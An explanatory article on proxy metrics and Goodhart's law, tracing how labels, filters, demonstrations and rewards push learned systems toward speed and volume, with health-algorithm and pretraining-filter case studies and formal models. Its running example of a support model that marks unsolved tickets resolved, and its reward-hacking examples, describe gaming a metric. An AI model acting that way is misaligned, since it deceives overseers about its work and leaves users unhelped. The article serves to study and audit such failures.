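# Proxy metrics in training data: how learned systems come to favour speed and volume over what is not measured

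## What a proxy metric is and why targeting it can fail

A proxy metric is a recorded quantity that people use in place of a goal. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and websites use clicks in place of interest. This matters in machine learning because a learned system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and the data contain only what somebody recorded. If the data contain the proxy metric and not the goal, training pushes the system towards the proxy metric.

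### A support desk

A company might run a help desk for its software. The desk's ticketing system logs when each ticket (one customer's request) opens and closes and how many minutes a staff member spent on it, but not whether the customer's problem was solved. Real service records can be similar. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues used a complete year of call-by-call records from a small bank's call centre and divided the service process into arrivals, customer patience and service durations. That breakdown is useful for deciding how many staff should answer phones, but it does not include whether the bank solved the caller's problem.

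The desk's goal is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, whether or not anyone measures it. They want customers' software to work again. Tickets closed per hour is the proxy metric. It measures throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. The rest of the goal is unmeasured value, such as whether the fix held or the reply was honest about a known bug.

The number of tickets closed can be a decent guide as long as nobody targets it. Someone who closes forty tickets a day probably knows the product better than someone who closes ten. Suppose the company trains a model to answer tickets and keeps whichever version closes the most. Early versions get better at finding the right help page, so they solve more problems and close more tickets. Later versions close still more by sending a polite stock reply and marking the ticket as resolved unless the customer writes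 back within a day. Closures keep rising while the number of solved problems levels off and then drops. This is proxy drift, in which a learned system moves towards behaviour that raises the proxy metric while progress on the goal stalls or reverses. The company's dashboard shows closures, so the decline doesn't appear there.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, measures this kind of movement by computing the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a sliding window of training. A value near 1 means the two still move together, and a fall towards 0 or below means they no longer do. The calculation needs a record of the true reward, which the support desk does not have.

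### Where the idea comes from

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by steering the growth of a chosen measure of the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure the central bank had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018) gives this history in a first-person account, which a central-banking blog reposted without giving the original source.

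In a speech at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes the speech as a fairly dry piece of econometrics, and the first-person account calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports somewhat firmer support from a 1985 comparison of several developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The oil shock and inflation of the period should have disturbed all the measures, so the difference points to targeting as the cause.

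The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a broader version slightly earlier, in a paper he presented in 1974 and published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples, taken from the sociologist Peter Blau, resembles the support desk. An employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and interviews became quick and ineffective. Rating staff by the number of people they placed in work led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils had learnt, so long as teachers were teaching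 for general competence and not for the test.

The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the audit of British universities. It is also the most absolute of the three. Goodhart said "tend to", and Campbell described a pressure that grows with use. Their weaker wording fits the support desk better, because the count there was a usable target for a while. Writers in economics, ecology and machine learning have since named similar failures, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) examines whether these share a mechanism or only look alike. According to its subtitle, proxy failure is "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems".

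### Why volume displaces quality

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a reason why the unmeasured part of a job can suffer. They consider a production worker whose employer wants a high volume of good-quality output but can easily measure only the volume. If the employer pays a piece rate (a fixed sum per item), the worker may turn out more items at the expense of quality. This can happen even if the worker is honest and hardworking, because attention is limited and the piece rate draws it towards producing more items.

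If the employer then secures quality through inspection, the worker may instead neglect or abuse the shared machines, whose condition nobody is measuring. Trying to repair a metric by adding one more measurement will probably shift the harm in a similar way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any one activity gets weaker as the activities competing for the same time get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when good measures of output are available. They apply this to a dispute of the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives, and the rest in another with weak ones. The support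 desk would then pay some staff per ticket to reset passwords and others a salary to handle cases of lost data.

The argument depends on tasks competing for a worker's attention, so it only partly applies to a model, which has no wage and does not tire. The imbalance between measured and unmeasured work still carries over. When training measures only minutes spent and conversations closed, a short reply that ends the conversation scores higher than one that asks another diagnostic question, and nothing in the data rewards asking it.

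### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal. The company promotes the person with last month's most closures, who is good at the job but also drew a run of password resets.
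- Extremal: an extreme value of the proxy can belong to conditions very unlike those in which people observed its link with the goal. Between twenty minutes a ticket and ten, the faster staff may well know the product better, but at thirty seconds nobody has read the ticket.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. The manager sets the software to close every ticket after two days of silence, which raises closures and solves nothing.
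- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, act on the proxy. Staff who earn a bonus per closure split one customer's problem into three tickets.

These kinds of failure often occur together, but they differ in how bad they are and in what would prevent them. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In their simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so the cases with the highest scores are still better than average, but not as good as their scores suggest. The promoted staff member disappoints a little, but the desk is still better off. The extremal kind can be much worse because the old relationship between the proxy and the goal may no longer hold.

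A causal failure can occur without any mistake about the facts. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who models wind speeds correctly but builds so many windmills that they change the wind. To illustrate adversarial failure, they retell the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

The paper offers simple models and no data, so a buyer can't learn from it how often each mechanism occurs in practice. According to the paper, all of the mechanisms matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy. In a learned system, optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection pushes the system towards high values of the proxy metric. Formal models such as the one in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguish cases where more pressure keeps helping from cases where it becomes useless or harmful.

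### How training uses the record

In supervised learning, developers give the model past cases, each with a label recording the outcome it should learn to predict. For the support desk, a case might be the text of a ticket and a draft reply, and the label might be whether the ticket closed within a day. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model only predicts, so the pressure towards fast closure arises when the company uses its predictions to choose replies, for example by sending the draft with the highest predicted chance of closure.

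Imitation learning trains a model to copy behaviour without considering the outcome. A model trained on staff replies to tickets learns to write similar replies. This training may not use a score, but a metric can still affect which replies the model learns from. If the company trains only on replies from its "top performers", and it picked them by tickets closed, the model learns the habits of people who close tickets quickly.

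Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system produces a reply, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards replies that earn more of it. The reward may come straight from a log, such as one point per closed ticket, or from a feedback signal, which is a record of people's responses to the system's output or of its test results. Because people cannot rate millions of replies, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human approval, and use its score as the training target. A system that learns this way can come across behaviour that appears nowhere in the records of what staff did, and keep it if the reward is high.

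### Gaming, copied gaming and reward hacking

People use "gaming the metric" to describe several different events. In the simplest case, people manipulate the metric themselves. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) lists American states where teachers and principals altered pupils' scores after education policy made those scores the main way to judge teachers. The support-desk equivalent is a staff member who closes unsolved tickets on the last day of the month.

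People can also game a model after its training is over. On the support desk, for example, customers might discover that the word "outage" moves a ticket up the queue. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a statistician who fits a prediction model to clean past records and publishes it. The people it will score then alter their own details and, other things being equal, make the largest changes to those that carry the most weight. The predictions come out too high, although nothing was wrong with the training data. If the statistician knows how difficult or expensive each change is for people, they can design the model to allow for it in advance.

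Copied gaming is a fault in the training records. If staff closed thousands of tickets unsolved, the log records those tickets as successes, and a model trained on it learns to treat a stock reply followed by closure as success. This can happen even after the gaming has stopped, for instance because the staff have left or the company has abolished the bonus. Thomas describes a human counterpart, in which an honest teacher who takes over a class with inflated scores appears to have made the pupils worse and may be fired as a result.

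Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward in ways the designers did not intend, and it can happen even if no person has ever gamed the metric. TDWI (2026), in a trade article, recounts two well-known examples from simulations. A boat in a racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a robot rewarded for moving quickly learned to make itself very tall and fall over. Cleaning up old records would not have prevented either behaviour, because neither was learned from records. An auditor who finds a support model closing tickets without solving them should therefore check whether staff used to do the same, and investigate the old labels first if they did or the reward first if they did not.

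### Overfitting, and metrics that never tracked the goal

Proxy drift is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has learned patterns peculiar to its training records, so it does badly on new cases even when judged by the proxy metric. For example, a model that predicts ticket closure might have learned that one customer's tickets always closed fast, for reasons that no longer apply. Developers catch this by testing the model on records they kept out of training.

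The same test cannot detect proxy drift, because the tickets set aside carry the same closure label as the rest. A model that has learned to close tickets without solving anything will still score highly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI benchmarks, explains that a good result on a fixed test shows low error on cases drawn from the same source, but cannot show how the model will do once conditions change. Deployment itself changes conditions, because customers then respond to the model's replies instead of the staff's.

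Other metrics are poor proxies even before anyone optimises for them. Thomas describes a study of which items in a patient's medical record best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which is a plausible cause of stroke. The researchers had data on who could get to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with the billing code for stroke, but not on who had actually had a stroke. The model was therefore largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. The label had mostly measured this from the start, so the researchers needed a different label. Weaker optimisation or more records with the same billing code would not have helped.

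## Finding where a metric enters the training data

A proxy metric can affect a learned system only through something used in training, such as a label, the choice of examples or a reward. An auditor can look for that influence by following the records from the goal to training. That path is short for the support desk, but for a large language model it may run through several earlier models, each trained on a different set of ratings.

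### The tracing procedure

1. Write down the goal and the decision the system will inform.
2. List what the organisation records about each case, and who or what creates each record.
3. List the parts of the goal that no record covers.
4. Follow each record to every point where it influences training.

The goal comes first because people who start with the database are tempted to pick one of its columns and call that the goal. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which draws its examples from health care, also asks people to state, before they touch the data, what an ideal algorithm would predict. An article from Brookings, the American think tank, calls this the "ideal target" and what the algorithm really predicts the "actual target". The gap between the two is label choice bias.

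The economist Mullainathan writes in *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy* that the same prediction can be sound for one decision and highly suspect for another. For example, a forecast of how long a ticket will take is useful for planning shifts but is a bad way to choose between two replies.

For the support desk, the second step lists opening and closing times, minutes spent, the name of the staff member and the text of the messages. The third lists whether the fix held, whether the reply was accurate and whether the customer simply gave up. In the fourth step, the auditor might find that somebody used closing times as the label, minutes spent to select transcripts for training, and staff names to pick the "top performers". A single record can enter the training data at several points, so it makes sense to keep looking after finding one.

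### Six entry points

The most obvious place for a metric to enter the training data is the label. It helps to check what event caused the label to be recorded. "Closed within a day" may mean that a customer confirmed the fix, that a staff member clicked a button or that a timer ran out, and the recorded value is the same in all three cases.

Filters are easier to miss. Suppose a company has 100 support transcripts. In 60 of them, staff solved the problem in 10 minutes. In the other 40, they closed the ticket after 5 minutes without solving it. To teach a model efficient support, the company keeps the fastest half, which contains all 40 unsolved transcripts and only 10 of the solved ones. The share of unsolved closings rises from 40% to 80%, while the average handling time falls from 8 minutes to 6. A model trained only to imitate these 50 transcripts learns to close tickets unsolved without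 ever receiving a reward.

A stricter filter makes this worse. If the company keeps the fastest 80 transcripts, half of them are unsolved, and if it keeps the fastest 40, all of them are. The effect of filtering by speed depends on whether solved cases tend to be faster or slower than unsolved ones. If staff had solved 60 problems in 5 minutes each and given up on the other 40 after 10, keeping the fastest half would have removed every unsolved case. The company can't tell from handling times alone whether the fast cases were the solved ones.

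Demonstrations, the examples that a model copies in imitation learning, can have the same fault even if nobody filters the transcripts. A staff member who spends 5 minutes on each ticket and solves none closes 12 an hour, while one who spends 10 minutes and solves them all closes 6, so the first ranks higher by closures. If the company uses that ranking to choose who writes the demonstrations, the ranking will appear in a management report and not in the training code.

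Developers can also keep every example and give some of them more weight. If each of the 100 transcripts is weighted in inverse proportion to its length in minutes, the 40 unsolved ones get 57% of the total weight. That is less than the 80% from the filter, but an auditor who checks the dataset will still find all 100 transcripts.

A metric can enter a reward as a bonus or as a penalty, such as a small deduction for every extra message. If the reward comes from a reward model, the search should also cover the people whose approval the model predicts, including what instructions they had and how long they spent on each reply. Developers also use metrics to decide which trained version to release, which adds optimisation pressure even if the metric played no part in training.

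The last entry point is an outcome that nobody recorded. Mullainathan calls one form of this the selective labels problem, in which the process under study also determines which data exist. Employers, for example, see the job performance only of people they hired. On the support desk, neither a satisfied customer nor one who gave up writes again, so a rule that treats silence as success labels both as successes. Deleting uncertain cases also skews training. If developers discard a certain kind of failed attempt, the model gets no penalty for failing that way. The makers of the coding tool Cursor ran into this loophole.

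### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A commercial algorithm widely used in American health care shows how much can depend on the label. Health systems used its risk score to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. From the 55th percentile up, the patient's doctor received a summary of the records and a prompt to consider enrolling them. The score was meant to find people who needed more care, but the label used to train it was the cost of their future care.

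Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score, using the number of chronic conditions and clinical measurements, including blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and kidney function. The Black patients were considerably sicker. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so a model that accurately predicted spending ranked Black patients too low.

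To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports in its abstract that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, also start at 17.7% but end at 36.1%, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

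The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

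| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two, so someone comparing them on accuracy could have defended any of the three. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, a difference that an accuracy figure would not have shown.

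Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from those with similar scores. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised that share to 26.9%. So when a supplier says that a human makes the final decision, that is weak evidence that the label does no harm, at least if the human sees the score first.

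Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

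This is good evidence that changing a label can correct a large error without a new kind of model. The 84% refers to a gap in the data at a given score, so it does not measure how much healthier anyone became. The new label probably still misses illness among people who rarely see a doctor, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a diagnosis. The clinical measurements in the original comparison are some protection against this, but they too exist only for patients who were tested.

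### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

The manufacturer's choice of cost was fairly ordinary. Cost is easy to find in insurance claims, and the programme existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the same approach in non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies. They objected to it even on financial grounds, because programmes like this one mainly prevent medical crises, but they increase spending on things like primary care, so total cost does not match what the programmes achieve.

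Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, generalise from cases like this. They argue that algorithms trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others. The health algorithm suggests why. Mullainathan's slides describe it as well calibrated by race for total cost, meaning that its predicted costs matched actual costs for both Black and White patients. An auditor who checked its predictions against its label, separately for each race, would have found nothing wrong, because the fault showed up only when the predictions were compared with something other than the label.

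Mullainathan and Obermeyer had argued earlier, in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), that health records measure both the outcome and the patient's characteristics imperfectly, and that a model can magnify the errors in either. In the stroke model described above, the tendency to visit doctors affected both the label and the medical history that the model used to predict it.

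*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond medicine and race to systems that learn from human behaviour in general. A model that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis the radiologist made in the moment, but its users want the one the radiologist would reach after reflection. More data of the same kind would bring the model closer to the hurried diagnosis. The tracing procedure therefore needs separate lines for "what the expert did" and "what the expert would do with more time", and usually only the first belongs on the list of things recorded.

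Obermeyer and colleagues consider the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm, but acknowledge that there are often confusingly many options, each with its own drawbacks. A buyer would do well to ask for results under more than one label, since the table above required no new data.

### Quality filters for language-model text

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, in a stage called pre-training. Nobody can read all of this text, so developers select from it with filters, each of which uses a proxy for quality.

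OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. OpenAI kept only the pages whose links had received enough votes, using the votes in place of a human judgement that a page was worth reading. The votes record what one site's users liked, which overlaps with accuracy and usefulness but is not the same.

Developers have since moved towards classifiers, small models that score each page, but votes can still affect those scores. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a large public dataset built using two such classifiers. One learned to recognise good text from instruction data and high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Votes on those posts can therefore influence a language model even if it was not trained on the posts themselves.

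A typical classifier filter needs a small reference set of text that its developers regard as good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of questions and answers. The classifier learns to tell this set from ordinary web text, scores every page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and passes on the top few per cent. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, list GPT-3, Llama and PaLM among the models whose developers have used filters like this. They also show why the usual description, that the filter finds text resembling the reference set, is inaccurate. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

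s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 20% of both. They score 0.5. If worked physics problems make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, they score about 0.95, even though recipes are ten times as typical of the reference set. The filter prefers whatever separates the reference set from the web.

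To see whether this matters in practice, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters (small by current standards) on text filtered with various reference sets and degrees of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a question-answering benchmark. If the filters had been selecting text like the reference set, stricter filtering should also have made the models steadily better at predicting the reference text. With every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions, the models' predictions of that text improved up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, strict filtering made these predictions worse than no filtering did.

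In another experiment, the researchers filtered a web crawl to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set to filter the crawl again, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. Filtering again therefore worked better than training on the supposedly ideal reference set, though that set was itself filtered web text and not hand-picked.

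These results favour the filters if the goal is to do well on benchmarks of this kind. Nait Saada and colleagues doubt that the scores measure quality in any wider sense. They recommend treating such filters as a way to remove bad text at scale and to align models with the tests developers use. This makes the benchmark another proxy metric to trace in the pipeline, and a buyer whose tasks look nothing like the benchmark has less reason to trust the filter.

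*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested filters for "educational" text. To make these filters, developers have a large language model score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a much smaller classifier to imitate the scores. For the test, a language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. If the filters measured only educational content, the scores should have barely moved. With the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two other classifiers shifted further. At the usual cut-off of 3, the FineWeb-Edu filter rejected the original but admitted the rewrite for about 6% of documents (the paper's abstract gives about 7%).

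The labels seem to be partly at fault. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 documents using the same instructions as the large model, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. They acknowledge that the rewriting may also have altered some of the content. The study shows that style can influence the filter, but it does not show how this affects a finished model, because the researchers did not train one on the extra documents.

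*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites research finding that classifier filters may also remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the reference set is an encyclopaedia, informal writing looks more like the web and gets a low score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz likewise found that the educational filter favoured some subjects, including science, over others. Some developers also use quality scores to decide the order in which a model sees its text, so the same preference can affect training through the order as well as the selection.

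One response is to judge a filter by its effect on a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small language models, tests candidate reference examples in training and keeps those that noticeably improve a model's performance. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) makes a fuller comparison. It trains a one-billion-parameter model on each filter's output and ranks the filters by average benchmark results. It also examines the 20 documents that rose most and the 20 that fell most when one classifier replaced another. Reading these documents takes little effort and can reveal a preference for tidy grammar or odd symbols that an average score would hide. The training runs are a stronger test, but they measure only what the benchmarks cover.

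### What to ask a supplier

Buyers can rarely inspect the training data, so they usually have to trace a metric by questioning the supplier. Each question below covers one point where a metric can enter the data. A supplier that knows its own system should already have most of the documents needed for the answers.

| Question | Documents that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the system for, and which decision does it inform? | The original specification, with its date |
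| What event creates the label? | The data dictionary, the code that computes the label, and the instructions to human or automated labellers |
| What happens under a different label? | Results for the same cases with at least one alternative |
| Which examples did you drop? | Each filter's rule and cut-off, counts before and after, and a random sample of what it removed |
| Who wrote the demonstrations, and why them? | The selection criteria and any ranking or bonus scheme behind them |
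| Do some examples count more than others, or come earlier? | The sampling weights and the training schedule |
| What raises or lowers the reward? | The reward formula or, for a reward model, its training data and the raters' instructions |
| Which outcomes are missing? | Counts of missing outcomes by group and cause, and the rule for handling them |
| How did you choose the version you released? | Evaluation results for the versions you rejected |

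Auditors should be wary of a label or filter described only by its purpose, such as "high-quality conversations" or "successful cases", and ask for the rule that produced it. They can check a rule such as "conversations that ended within six minutes".

If the supplier won't release the records, it can still draw 20 kept examples and 20 dropped ones at random and have someone who knows the work judge them against the goal, without knowing which were kept. In the transcript example, about 16 of the kept tickets would turn out to be unsolved, and none of the dropped ones would. For a prediction model, the supplier can repeat the health study's comparison by checking whether people with equal scores also do equally well on a measure that wasn't used to make the label.

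## Predicting when pursuing the metric will harm what is not measured

A buyer who finds a proxy metric in the training data still cannot tell whether it will do harm. A filter based on Reddit votes may still pick out readable pages, while a health programme that ranked patients by cost gave too few places to the sickest. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how such cases differ. These models are too simple to forecast how much harm a particular system will do, but an auditor can use them to decide which facts to check in advance.

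### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about piece rates rests on a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, putting t_1 into the first and t_2 into the second. This effort has a cost C(t) to the worker and a benefit B(t) to the employer. The employer cannot see the effort, only a signal for each task, x_i = t_i + e_i, where e_i is a random error with variance σ_i². The larger the variance, the harder the task is to measure.

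The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α_i for each unit of signal i. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus C(t), but dislikes pay that depends on luck, and the employer has to compensate for that. If the errors are independent, the best rates maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r (α_1²σ_1² + α_2²σ_2²),

where r measures the worker's dislike of risk and t is whatever effort the worker would choose at those rates.

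Suppose the employer cannot measure the second task at all, so that σ_2² is infinite. The best rate for the first task is then

α_1 = (B_1 − B_2 C_12/C_22) / (1 + r σ_1² (C_11 − C_12²/C_22)).

B_1 and B_2 are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C_12 is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C_11 and C_22 are how much it raises the cost of further effort on the same task. The best rate of pay for the measured task is lower if the tasks compete for attention, which makes C_12 positive, and higher if work on one makes the other easier, which makes C_12 negative.

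For example, suppose a worker does some careful work without extra pay, B_1, B_2, C_11, C_22 and r all equal 1, and C_12 equals 0.5. The employer measures quantity without error in all three of the following cases. If it also measures quality without error, the best rate for quantity is 1. That rate falls to 0.75 if the quality signal has an error variance of 1, and to 0.5 if there is no quality signal.

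In an extreme version, a builder renovating a house can put effort into care or into finishing on time, and the homeowner can measure only the finishing date. If the two kinds of effort are interchangeable and a job done without care is worthless, the best contract offers no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would shift all the effort to the deadline. This holds even for a builder who does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common, while commercial contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check its quality. They acknowledge that frequent design changes could also explain the difference.

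Their evidence from real firms is indirect. They cite research on electronics companies in which the best predictor of whether a company used its own employees to sell, rather than independent agents, was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. This fits the model, but it concerns how firms organise work and does not show that unmeasured work suffered.

### What carries over to a trained model

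A trained model has no wage, so the term containing r disappears, and so does this particular reason for weakening a reward whose own signal is noisy.

A trained model also has no aversion to effort, which affects the remedy. Lowering a piece rate works on people because they have other reasons to do careful work, such as enjoying it. If a support model's only reward is one point per closed ticket, halving that reward leaves the same replies with the highest scores. A weaker reward changes which behaviour scores highest only if the training objective contains something else, such as a score for accuracy or a penalty for moving far from earlier behaviour.

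Tasks also compete in a learned system but, as with the worker, the competition can be weak, and improving one task can even help the other. The early versions of the support model closed more tickets and also solved more problems. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the measured and unmeasured parts of the job are substitutes at the level of performance the system will reach.

### Values that share a budget

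*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition without a worker. A state of the world has L attributes that people care about, and its true value U rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

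The example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and its true value is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the two measured attributes both equal a, and the two unmeasured ones both equal c. If the system uses the whole budget, then 2a² + 2c² = 100, so c = √(50 − a²).

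| a | c | Proxy metric (2a) | True value (2a + 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first 6 points of improvement in the proxy add 2.4 to the true value, and the next 4 points reduce it by 4. The last 0.14 points alone reduce it by almost 2. Someone watching only the proxy would see it keep improving, with smaller gains towards the end, when each gain does the most damage to the true value.

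Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of budget an attribute's sensitivity. In this example it is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current level. At a = 2, the sensitivity is 0.25 for the measured attributes and about 0.07 for the others, so moving resources to the measured pair is worthwhile. The sensitivities are equal at a = 5. At a = 7, they are about 0.07 for the measured attributes and 0.5 for the others, so moving more resources to the measured pair does harm. Because the harm depends on which attributes are currently in short supply, a proxy that was useful one year can be damaging the next.

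Whether pursuing the metric does harm also depends on how much waste there was at the start. A badly run service can gain a lot from a crude metric. For example, if all four attributes begin at 2, their squares total only 16, and pushing the proxy to its maximum raises the true value from 8 to 14.1.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is that if the proxy rises continuously with every measured attribute and the system settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an unmeasured attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured one and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad. If something kept c from falling below 4 in the example, maximising the proxy would give a true value of 19.7, close to the best possible.

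Their second theorem is about when the loss has no limit. This depends on whether the set of possible states with a true value of at least u is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the set is compact for every u, optimising the proxy will eventually push the true value below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, provided that an unmeasured attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the system can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the true value keeps returning to u or more.

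A smaller example than theirs shows how the loss can be unlimited. Let m be measured and n unmeasured, let the true value be m + n, and let the constraint be e^m + e^n ≤ 2. Both m and n start at 0. The measured m cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, however low n goes. Moving n from −3 to −10 raises m only from 0.668 to 0.693, while the true value falls from −2.3 to −9.3. If n has no floor, pursuing m lowers the true value without limit.

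Unlimited harm thus requires all of the following:

- The proxy leaves out something people care about.
- Every attribute uses up part of the shared budget.
- Further gains in the measured attributes eventually cost more than they are worth.
- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall very low.
- The system carries on to the limit of the proxy.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the third. The theorems do not guarantee the early gains in the table, which also depend on the system wasting nothing. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the system ruins an unmeasured attribute for a tiny improvement in a measured one, and the true value falls from the first step.

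### Measuring everything with the wrong weights

The theorems cover only proxies that omit an attribute. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses more generally when maximising a proxy is harmful, and objects that a proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be too simple. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to such proxies, which weigh the attributes differently from how people do.

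Their result concerns the frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. If the possible states are bounded and some frontier state has a true value of η or less, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute, yet maximizing it drives the true value to η or below. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has reliable data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs the two, it might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

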